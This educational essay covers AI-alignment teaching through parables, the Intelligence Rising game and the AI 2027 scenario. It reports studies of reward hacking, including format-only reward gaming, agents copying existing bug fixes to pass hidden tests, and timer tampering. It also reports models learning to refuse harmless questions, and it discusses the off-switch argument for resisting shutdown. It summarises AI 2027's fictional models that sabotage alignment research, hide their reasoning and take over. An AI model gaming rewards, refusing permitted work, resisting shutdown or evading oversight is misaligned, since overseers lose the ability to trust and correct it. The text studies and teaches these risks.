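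### A model that learned the format

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a real case small enough to discuss alongside the parable. A model learned to answer questions about charts through reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, it rose 4.7-fold but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, a kind of failure researchers call reward hacking. Accuracy improved by 0.172 for each unit of reward gained, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 when the reward also took account of the answer itself.

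The case matches the parables in the most basic way, since training improved what the reward measured but did little for what the researchers wanted. This required neither programming the model to cheat nor any ill will on its part. The case lacks the rest of the paperclip story, because the model didn't need a plan, extra resources or control of an off switch to get its reward, and a better reward produced better results. The model's accuracy also improved slightly, whereas the maximiser destroys everything outside its goal.

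A reward that ignores the answer is an obvious mistake. The researchers also describe a subtler one, in which refusing and answering earn unequal rewards and a model can learn to refuse harmless questions. This is closer to Speedy's case, because someone has given a reasonable aim, caution, the wrong weight.

### A single goal, a different kind of training and a silly example

Critics object that the parables assume a single fixed goal. Bostrom conceded that people may have no top goal and limited his argument to AI systems that do. The objection doesn't apply to *Runaround*, where Speedy has three aims and still fails. The calculation that favours resisting shutdown also holds for an agent with several goals, provided that shutdown would interfere with most of them. It fails if one of the goals is to accept correction and the agent gives that goal enough weight. Students can't learn from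 the parable whether real systems will meet that condition.

A more serious objection is that developers don't write a goal into today's language models. They train them to predict text and then adjust them with rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes three sources of reward: human feedback, feedback from another AI, and automatic checks of answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The resulting model may pursue something other than what earned the reward, or nothing consistently. In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, the systems likewise acquire their goals during training.

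Rewards can be incomplete in the same way as wishes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how developers create practice tasks for coding agents. They copy a public software project, return it to its state before someone fixed a known bug, and run hidden tests on the agent's repair. An agent can pass by recovering the existing fix from the copied project instead of working one out.

Further reinforcement learning may make such behaviour more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks. V3 exploited flaws in the scoring at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which reports these figures, considers the comparison suggestive but notes that it covers only one model family. It also warns against using a single rate for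 different kinds of exploit, such as tampering with the timer that measures a program's speed and neglecting a quality that nobody measures. The parable therefore describes a real pressure in training, but it does not explain well how a model comes to have goals.

The paperclips also sound silly. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the goal is deliberately one that nobody is likely to give a powerful AI and that carries little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. Starting with paperclips is therefore useful, since students would otherwise argue about whether the goal justified the harm. Once they understand the arithmetic, the class should move on to a goal that a company might really set, such as increasing viewing time.

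### In the classroom

Some university courses use this material, though often as background. For a class on morality in *Philosophy of AI*, a seminar at the University of Washington, Moore (2023) listed *Runaround* as an optional creative piece alongside Elizabeth Bear's "Dolly", which is also in the computing ethics textbook. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, a course at the University of Minnesota Morris, lists a philosophical article about the Three Laws and a text by Russell. Queens College (2025) recommended *Human Compatible* to students who wanted to buy a book for its online course.

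*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a course with a week on instrumental rationality and the orthogonality thesis, for which the required readings are Bostrom's later paper "The Superintelligent Will" and an article by Stuart Armstrong. These readings give students a fuller version of the argument behind the paperclip maximiser than the parable does. None of these courses lists *Universal Paperclips*.

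No published study appears to have tested whether any of the three stories, or the game, helps students understand alignment. A teacher could test the paperclip parable by giving it to one group and giving another the same argument without the story, then asking both to work through the off-switch calculation with one assumption changed. Students who have learned only that AI is dangerous would answer that the machine disables its switch, whatever the assumptions.

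## Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies through a decade or more of rapid progress in AI. It deals with the danger that companies and governments that understand the risks will rush ahead anyway for fear of losing to one another, whereas each of the earlier parables has one machine and one set of faulty instructions.

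In July 2017, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) ran a three-person role-play about the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, an introduction to the game, the role-play "did not end well". For the next two years, Avin and others ran free-form games in which players chose their own roles and actions. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) counted more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. One game's story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, and a Chinese city on Mars in preparation. Someone had also built a human-level AI, and informed sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

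The games varied too much to show many patterns, so in 2019 the designers introduced fixed teams, resources and a list of technologies to research. An online version followed in 2020.

### Exploring the future and raising the alarm

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives the game two purposes: exploring plausible AI futures and raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. CSER states the second more bluntly, saying it wants radically transformative AI and its risks to "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students of AI governance. Radically transformative AI means AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

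These purposes can conflict, because people who explore the future hope to be surprised, while people who raise awareness already know what they want the audience to learn. A session that made an unlikely catastrophe feel likely would meet CSER's aim just as well as one that made a player less complacent.

Prussian officers used wargames to teach strategy from around 1800, and by the 1960s analysts were using them to study nuclear war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of wargame. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players explain how they would respond to a situation, but their answers usually don't affect what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, players' choices have consequences, which one facilitator can often work out. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Most teaching games are tabletop exercises, and the designers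 of Intelligence Rising classify it as one.

An AI race suits role-play well. Avin and colleagues cite Parson, who recommends the method when the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, their options are unclear and many complex organisations may have to work together. Armstrong adds the conditions that the parties be in conflict and that large changes be likely. A rival player can interrupt the single line of events that someone thinking alone tends to follow.

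The same paper cites evidence that role-play improves forecasts. Green, Graefe and Armstrong found that both experts and novices predicted decisions in conflicts badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the conflicts did much better. But the researchers could compare the predictions with what the real parties had decided, which nobody can do for a race to build transformative AI. Better forecasts also aren't evidence that players learn anything lasting.

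### How a turn works

Most games have eight to twelve players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing companies. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces the rules, lists the teams as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber power. There are four to six rounds, each of which lasts about half an hour and represents two years.

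The teams first negotiate, then choose their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team takes two policy actions, at least one of them public. Players describe the actions in their own words, so a government might tax a company, blockade an island or offer visas to foreign researchers. Teams have to prioritize, because a government that uses its two actions on unemployment and an election has none left for AI safety.

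Each team also assigns its researchers, whom the game calls "AI talent", to projects on a technology tree, where earlier discoveries unlock later ones. In the online version, the tree has two branches, one for language and understanding the world and one for learning to act in complex environments. Discoveries lead to products and capabilities. For example, an early language technology can earn a team a point of budget through a text product or a point of soft power through automated propaganda. The top of the tree has two forms of radically transformative AI: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single agent pursuing goals, and a broad collection of AI services.

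The facilitator then rolls six-sided dice to decide what happens, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success, and narrates the results. Teams can keep research and one of their actions secret, and the facilitator resolves those privately. New products create "concerns", such as disinformation, which lower global stability unless someone deals with them.

A team wins by safely developing AGI or the collection of services, or by keeping one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops transformative AI without enough safety work. The slides list no way for everyone to win.

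### One round

Suppose AGI is one discovery away, and a safety project that would make it less dangerous is unfinished. Alphabet has six researchers and Tencent has four. Each researcher gives the team one die, and one success completes a project. These numbers, and those for safety below, are invented.

| Team | In public | In secret | Why this seems sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Retrains workers whom AI has replaced | Helps Alphabet guard its research | An election is due, and a theft would wipe out the American lead |
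| China | Proposes a safety treaty | Tries to hack Alphabet | If the treaty fails, China will need the research |
| Alphabet | Welcomes the treaty | Puts all six researchers on AGI | Tencent may be about to do the same |
| Tencent | Welcomes the treaty | Puts all four researchers on AGI | It is behind and can't afford to divide its staff |

Alphabet has a 91% chance of success if it puts all six researchers on AGI. If it moved three to safety, it would have a 70% chance of completing each project. But it expects Tencent to put all four of its researchers on AGI, which gives Tencent an 80% chance of success. Splitting the staff would therefore raise the risk that only Tencent gets AGI from 7% to 24%. Tencent has even more reason not to split, because moving two researchers to safety would raise the risk that only Alphabet gets AGI from 18% to 41%.

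So both companies race, and there is a 73% chance that both succeed. Suppose an AGI is safe 60% of the time without the safety project and 90% of the time with it. In this game, each team that develops transformative AI rolls separately for safety, and one failed roll means a bad outcome for everyone. If both companies deploy without the safety project, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. It would be 81% if both had done the project first and 54% if only one had. In that last case, the more careful company would do all the safety work and still depend on its rival's roll.

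This can happen even if no player is reckless or ignorant. The government teams could change the outcome by checking where the researchers are, but they have used this round's actions on other things.

### What happened in 43 games

A 2025 paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Three of the researchers facilitated the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Seven were for university courses, all in Britain, and six were for student groups. Others were for think tanks, AI companies, insurers and training programmes, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common.

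A race between companies almost always developed when research was public. The companies spent time persuading governments that safety mattered, but when transformative AI came within reach they tended to neglect safety until the last moment or try to get governments to pay for it. Theft of AI systems or research secrets was one of the most common events. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

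International agreements to slow down or jointly develop the technology were rare, and at least one party usually broke them. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Games went better when states began to cooperate early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check compliance. Some teams paused research before reaching transformative AI, which often helped. But no team that had it within reach chose to delay deployment for safety reasons, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

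Running the games also changed the facilitators' views. They became more worried that a race could lead to war, and came to think that changing the incentives of companies and governments matters more than giving them information. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected Western countries' autonomy, because they had seen players on the Chinese team take safety at least as seriously as those on the American team. But they observed that their players, mostly from Europe and North America, were less comfortable playing China. The Chinese team's choices therefore reflected how Westerners interested in AI imagine a Chinese government would behave, which is poor evidence of how the real one would.

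The way these observations were gathered limits their precision. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. For the paper, each facilitator reviewed their own forms and listed their impressions, and a fourth author, who had not run any games, led a session in which they grouped the results. The paper's statements that something happened in "most games" or "a large minority" are based mainly on the facilitators' recollection rather than a count.

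### Lessons built into the rules

Several of the recurring outcomes follow from the game's rules, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' own descriptions of it make clear.

| What kept happening | What in the game encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted too late to problems caused by companies | The designers made companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early |
| States built up military and cyber power | A three-point lead in either can win the game |
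| American elections disrupted long-term agreements | The United States has an election every two turns, which the facilitator decides partly by dice |
| China nationalised its companies more easily | The American team's attempts have to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition from Congress and the courts |

A result that follows from the game's rules can still be true. The United States does hold elections every four years, and an American president probably would find it harder to nationalise a technology company. The designers had reasons for each of these rules. But getting the expected result in play doesn't confirm that they were right, any more than plugging numbers into a formula confirms the formula.

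The lack of a shared victory probably matters most. If all four teams in the round above won whenever every AGI anyone built was safe, Alphabet would lose nothing if Tencent built one first, and it would have no reason to keep its researchers off the safety project. The players would be just as clever and selfish as before, but they would no longer gain by racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly, though not explicitly, zero-sum, and they connect the players' deceptions with this.

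The facilitator's judgement also affects the results. Players can attempt almost anything, so the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether a blockade works or how safe a new system is. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* includes a comment from someone who had played two similar games and wished for faithful responses to players' creative strategies. In practice, this depended on the game master improvising good rulings quickly. In Intelligence Rising, the three people who made these rulings had also designed the game, and they later wrote the paper. They exchanged lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent facilitators would be.

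The players were not a neutral sample either. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. People who have read about AI races know how one is supposed to go, and they may play it that way.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that as designers and facilitators they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly, and ask readers to keep this in mind. They would like other teams to build games about AI and compare results. Still, they recommend that governments consider strict regulation before there is scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm, and study nationalisation early. The games add little support for either recommendation, though there may be good arguments for both.

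Some observations are harder to attribute to the rules. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns together and planned joint actions, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The refusal to delay deployment is also informative, since players could have chosen to delay and many of them cared about safety. But a team that waits near the end of a four-hour session may never get another turn, whereas a real company could still act the next day.

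Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a type of policy game, from a classification by Bartels, in which designers vary the conditions to see how players' decisions change. Intelligence Rising could be used this way to test how much its rules matter, by running it with and without a shared victory and with different facilitators. The 2025 paper contains no such comparison.

### An AI race between strangers

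A behavioural experiment avoids two of these problems, because it needs no facilitator to judge the moves and its participants don't have to know anything about AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. Each Unsafe choice increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything they had earned. For someone who always chose Unsafe, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

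The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. In further analysis of the data from 338 participants, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and less likely when they were ahead. The researchers suggest that fear of falling behind drives unsafe development. Because they hadn't planned this analysis, a new experiment would have to confirm the patterns.

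The payoffs also favour some risk-taking. In a nine-round race with the maximum risk at 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie, split the prize and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it, so the expected earnings rise to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han list among the study's limits that they never varied the competition itself. A failure also hurt only the player who had caused it, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe that is central to Intelligence Rising. It is still useful evidence that people with no stake in the debate respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves.

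### Does it teach anything?

The designers justify the game more by experience than by prediction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that players' beliefs can change a great deal, and that a concrete path from the present to a very different future lets people discuss ideas that might otherwise seem too speculative to raise at work. Rivals with other goals upset players' plans, which teaches humility. Players also learn how important computer security is and see why an organisation they distrust might act as it does. The facilitators believe this often works better than abstract discussion.

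These benefits are plausible, and most don't require the game to predict anything correctly. A student who has just broken a treaty to avoid losing understands the temptation better than one who has only read about it. But as the facilitators acknowledge, they formed these impressions by talking to players during and just after the game, when people are likely to be enthusiastic.

Better evidence has been planned for some time. CSER describes surveys of players before and after the game and promises publications "shortly", and the 2025 paper announces a separate study using surveys and interviews. No results from either appear to have been published by December 2026. These studies should distinguish players who have become more worried about AI from players who understand it better. If a survey found only that transformative AI now felt more plausible to players, it would show that the game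 had met one of its makers' aims, but not that the players' new beliefs were more accurate.

The designers set AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had expected. By 2024, to the designers' chagrin, the game's timeline had proved closer to reality than those estimates. Players who left with shorter timelines were therefore better informed, but the designers had not chosen the faster pace for its accuracy.

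### Newer versions

The designers have kept changing the game. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", which sets out measures for governing advanced AI just as the technology tree sets out research. They had often noticed that players on government teams struggled to think of effective regulations, and the policy tree could help with this. The 2025 paper excludes games played with the policy tree, so its findings describe the older version. By March 2025, when Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reported on the game, its companies could include OpenAI and DeepSeek.

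Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising, has also worked with Google DeepMind on a game about AI in scientific research. Brammer, Vora and colleagues explain in *Science 2030* that policymakers, funders, academics and company laboratories must work together in science but have different incentives and timelines. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a public session on the game that June, with speakers from DeepMind, the charity and a British government research agency. The game's subject suits science students who will apply for grants and publish papers better than a superpower race does.

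Another game, played in Amsterdam and described by HvA, a university of applied sciences there, has a wider range of roles: five teams for major powers and technology companies, an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried other roles in their early games and found that those without control over advanced AI research had few options and little effect on the outcome. That may be realistic, but it also reflects the facilitators' decisions about what an activist could achieve. Avin and colleagues list the focus on powerful people as a limitation. A class that plays only presidents and chief executives will hear little from the people affected by their decisions.

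### Using it in a course

Time is the main practical obstacle. A full game takes four to five hours and a shortened one about three, and Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it further don't work. The game also needs a facilitator who can improvise the consequences of a cyberattack or a trade embargo. Playing in person is worth the extra effort, because the designers found online players more easily distracted and less inventive. Students should read about their roles beforehand, since few of them know what the head of an AI laboratory worries about.

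Every game should end with a discussion, for which Avin and colleagues give a useful outline. The facilitator reveals all the secret moves, the players judge how well they served their roles, and everyone can dispute how the facilitator resolved an action. The facilitator also tells the players that the timeline is deliberately fast.

After the game, a teacher could ask students to pick the event that decided it and work out whether that event came from a player's choice, a dice roll, a rule or the facilitator's judgement. The students could then replay the last round with one rule changed, such as adding a shared victory or letting each government inspect the other's research. If the companies stop racing, the class can discuss what it would take to make the same change in the real world, and who would try to prevent it.

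## AI 2027 as a class reading and a tabletop exercise

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a future written in advance, with dates and with figures for everything from computing power to the size of a protest, whereas players of Intelligence Rising invent the future as they play. Students can read the scenario before class and debate it month by month. Several courses assign it alongside an essay that rejects its main premise. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has also built a role-playing game on the same subject, in which someone plays the AI.

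### From coding agents to a vote

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but do many other tasks badly. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research, which drives the plot because each model helps the company build the next one sooner.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors use a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. If OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which they estimate account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.

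| Date in the scenario | Model | Multiplier | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-defined coding problems fast, but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Codes better than any human; 200,000 copies run at once |

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which greatly narrows OpenBrain's lead and makes both sides more afraid of losing. OpenBrain's safety team can't tell whether its models are aligned. The company writes down the goals and rules it wants a model to follow and trains the model on them, but it can't look inside the model to check the result. Agent-3 fabricates data less often as its training goes on, which may mean that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying.

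Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarised the rest of the plot in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). Over 2027 the models develop goals that differ from people's, and staff find signs that the models are sabotaging alignment research. An employee resigns and leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. China is only a few months behind when a committee of officials and company executives votes on whether to slow down.

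In the "race" ending, they carry on. The AIs now do all the research, so they can give each new generation their own goals. Companies and governments hand them more and more work, and robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese AIs broker a treaty that seems to end the race, but both are misaligned. In 2030, once they can survive without people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

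In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. Its staff think, correctly, that the new models are aligned, but they can't be certain. The two countries again make a deal, this time between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one.

### How they wrote it and what they claim

Lifland produced a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

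The team wrote the race ending first, and Lifland thinks it is the more likely of the two. He says they added the slowdown ending partly to work out what success might look like, and partly because they worried that readers would take a single ending as a sign of overconfidence. They tried for some time to write a version in which the world slows down long enough to solve alignment even if it proves difficult, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published version, two or three months happen to be enough. Students should know this before they treat the slowdown ending as a plan. The team says explicitly that the scenario isn't a recommendation.

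*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess and states a goal of "predictive accuracy", but also says it shows one of many possible futures. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the forecasters' modal, or most likely, year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The difference confuses many readers. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, no other year more than 15%, and the years after 2027 a combined 70%, their modal year is 2027 but their median is later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander advised readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is well towards the fast end of what he thought plausible.

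The AI 2027 team's confidence varies within the story. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends, but they thought progress in 2027 might be up to five times slower or faster than they described. Lifland recalls that they gave the particular goals their AIs end up with a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Dates that moved out and came back

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later soon after publication. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that codes better than the best engineers had slipped to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. The forecasts later moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all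 its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, went further in November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The forecasts cover different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable, but they have clearly moved toward earlier dates overall. A teacher who relies on an article from late 2025 will tell students that the authors have backed away from 2027, which is no longer true.

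The team has also graded its own predictions. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year's progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI fell short of the 85% that the scenario predicted for mid-2025. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures were counted and how they were combined.

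They judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In the story, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, but it doesn't appear to have done either. But Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones, close to the six months predicted. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose.

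An independent scorecard from April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, counts 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Excluding the 13 rated "emerging" and the 9 that can't be tested yet raises the score to 27 of 31 (87%). Counting only the 14 confirmed predictions lowers it to 14 of 53 (26%). Students could grade a dozen predictions themselves before seeing anyone else's score, which would show them how much the result depends on the categories.

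AI's contribution to research is the hardest part of the scenario to grade and the most important to its plot. In February it received a very low score, which a team member, in a discussion at Second Thoughts, attributed mostly to the team having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in the first place. By November the team judged AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. It based this on a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. In August, the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of acceleration this large by November. The change from the worst grade to five months ahead within a year reflects rapid progress, but also how uncertain the estimates are.

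Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the conclusions drawn from METR's report. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best model instead of an older one, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He also argues that we can't tell from evidence about automating AI research whether the resulting systems will surpass experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect.

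His last argument applies to the scenario as a whole. The scenario's forecasting record so far covers coding, computing power and company revenue. That record gives a class good reason to take the first half of the story seriously, but successful predictions about coding are weak evidence that AIs will acquire hostile goals or that a committee will vote to race.

### The opposing essay

In autumn 2025, students in CS 2881r, Boaz Barak's course on AI safety at Harvard, read *AI 2027* in the first week. They read it alongside METR's research on the length of tasks AI can complete and "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Three of the students, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, wrote up the week.

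Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject both the utopian and the catastrophic scenarios that treat it as a new superintelligent species. They argue that society will adopt AI models slowly, however quickly laboratories improve them, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and people need to understand how a system reaches its answers. They also doubt that test scores translate into useful work, since a model that scores in the top 10% on the bar exam isn't necessarily a competent lawyer.

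Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents, misuse and arms races, but think societies can handle these through regulation and market incentives, much as they have handled the risks of other technologies. They also expect people to stay in control of AI because there are political and business incentives for it. They want governments to gather evidence, require transparency and build resilience (the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt). They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this could reduce competition and make society more fragile.

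The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, replies that AI is an abnormal technology because it can help to improve itself, which electricity never could. Students benefit from reading both texts. If they read only Narayanan and Kapoor, they could easily miss that OpenBrain hardly needs customers for its most advanced models. It keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house and uses them for research, so hospitals' caution about adopting AI doesn't slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor, in turn, can prompt students to question something they might not if they read the scenario alone, which is how robots could fill the world with factories within a few years. This would require land, permits, power stations and supply chains, so the case for slow adoption is much stronger there.

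The policies follow from the forecasts. In November, Lifland and his colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which makes sense if AI could soon take over its own development. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such a pause would give up a great deal for little protection. Students who begin by arguing about the pause will probably talk past one another, so a teacher should first ask students what they expect AI to be able to do, and where.

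METR's data gave the Harvard class some common ground. The researchers timed people on software tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, that length was about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A month of full-time work is about 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in the summer of 2029. AI 2027 cites a faster rate since 2024, one doubling every four months. At that rate the date is autumn 2027, so a small disagreement about the trend moves the story by almost two years.

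Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of METR's measurements and still deny that they show what the scenario depends on. The students similarly questioned whether the tests capture how messy real software projects are, and pointed out that some tasks take people a long time because they are tedious, not difficult.

Other courses have paired the same two texts. A spring 2026 course on AI and humanity assigned them for one class, but only the students leading the discussion had to read both. The others could choose one, which saves time but leaves some students to learn the opposing view only from their classmates. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, opens his draft syllabus on the political economy of AI, posted on Programmable Mutter, with a week called "Different Stories about the AI Transition". That week also includes an article he co-wrote that treats large AI models as cultural and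 social technologies, and an essay by Helen Toner on unresolved debates about AI's future. The additions are useful because reading only two texts can suggest that there are only two positions and that the reasonable view lies halfway between them.

The pairing is also lopsided because AI 2027 is a thriller, while Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is an argument. A student may remember the stolen model long after forgetting the point about the bar exam. Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited people to write competing scenarios and offered prizes for the best ones. A class could write one based on the essay, describing 2027 month by month, with a hospital that takes all year to approve one AI system. Alternatively, students could reduce AI 2027 to a page of numbered claims and compare those with the essay.

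### What the Harvard students objected to

Chooi and colleagues recorded four objections to the scenario and the answers given to them. Several students wondered why the predictions were so specific and included so many details that seemed subjective. The answer was that the scenario isn't a conventional forecast. It is one path that could result from starting with reasonable beliefs about the present and repeatedly choosing a plausible next step, though not necessarily the most likely path. This is a fair defence of the details, but it claims less than "AI 2027" does, which presents the scenario as its authors' best guess.

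Another objection was to using words like "want" and "believe" for systems that only predict the next token, or piece of text. One reply was that people could also be described as merely predicting their next action, and that this process still produces concepts and models of the world. Another was that people already speak of companies and nations as having intentions. A third was that sometimes it doesn't matter whether an AI really has goals, only what effect its actions have. This last reply works for many harms but not for the whole plot. The AIs in the race ending pass their goals on to their successors and wait years before acting, so their goals have to be fairly stable. The scenario's own researchers suspect that the idea of an AI's "true goals" is a massive oversimplification.

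Students also thought the timeline was too short, given how slowly people adopt new technology. Atticus Wang, one of the three who wrote up the class, answered that competition and the labs' own use of AI cause most of the trouble, and that neither requires the public to adopt each new model. This is a good answer for 2027 but less convincing for the years that follow, when the AIs need factories and a place in government.

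The fourth objection was that if an arms race causes so much of the danger, controls on exporting chips to China should have been at the top of the authors' list of policies. Kokotajlo replied that export controls were probably good, but that the United States would waste even a two-year lead. He thought it would probably let China steal the models, and would speed ahead instead of using the time to pause or proceed carefully. On his view, security and the willingness to slow down are more urgent than the lead itself. Students could test this view against the slowdown ending, in which a few months are enough only because OpenBrain uses them well and is lucky.

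While discussing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the class also debated whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering helps people check it or might persuade them to trust a polished mistake. The question matters for the scenario because in March 2027 OpenBrain gives its models a way to think without words. AI 2027 acknowledges that if AIs still reason mostly in honest, readable English when they take over AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more hopeful. A teacher who wants to change one assumption could start with how the models reason.

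### Eight likely steps

Simple arithmetic supports the complaint about detail. If the race ending depends on eight steps, and each has an 85% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the ending has about a 27% chance. The 85% figure is invented, but it is a generous estimate.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| 1. AI learns to do nearly all coding | 85% |
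| 2. It speeds up AI research several times over | 72% |
| 3. China steals a leading model | 61% |
| 4. The models develop goals nobody intended | 52% |
| 5. Safety tests fail to settle whether they have | 44% |
| 6. The committee votes to keep racing | 38% |
| 7. The models pass their goals on to their successors | 32% |
| 8. They gain enough power to take over | 27% |

A reader who finds every step likely should therefore still put the odds against the whole story at almost three to one. If each step has a 95% chance, the whole story has a 66% chance, and at 70% per step it has a 6% chance, so students who differ only slightly on each step can reach very different estimates for the whole story.

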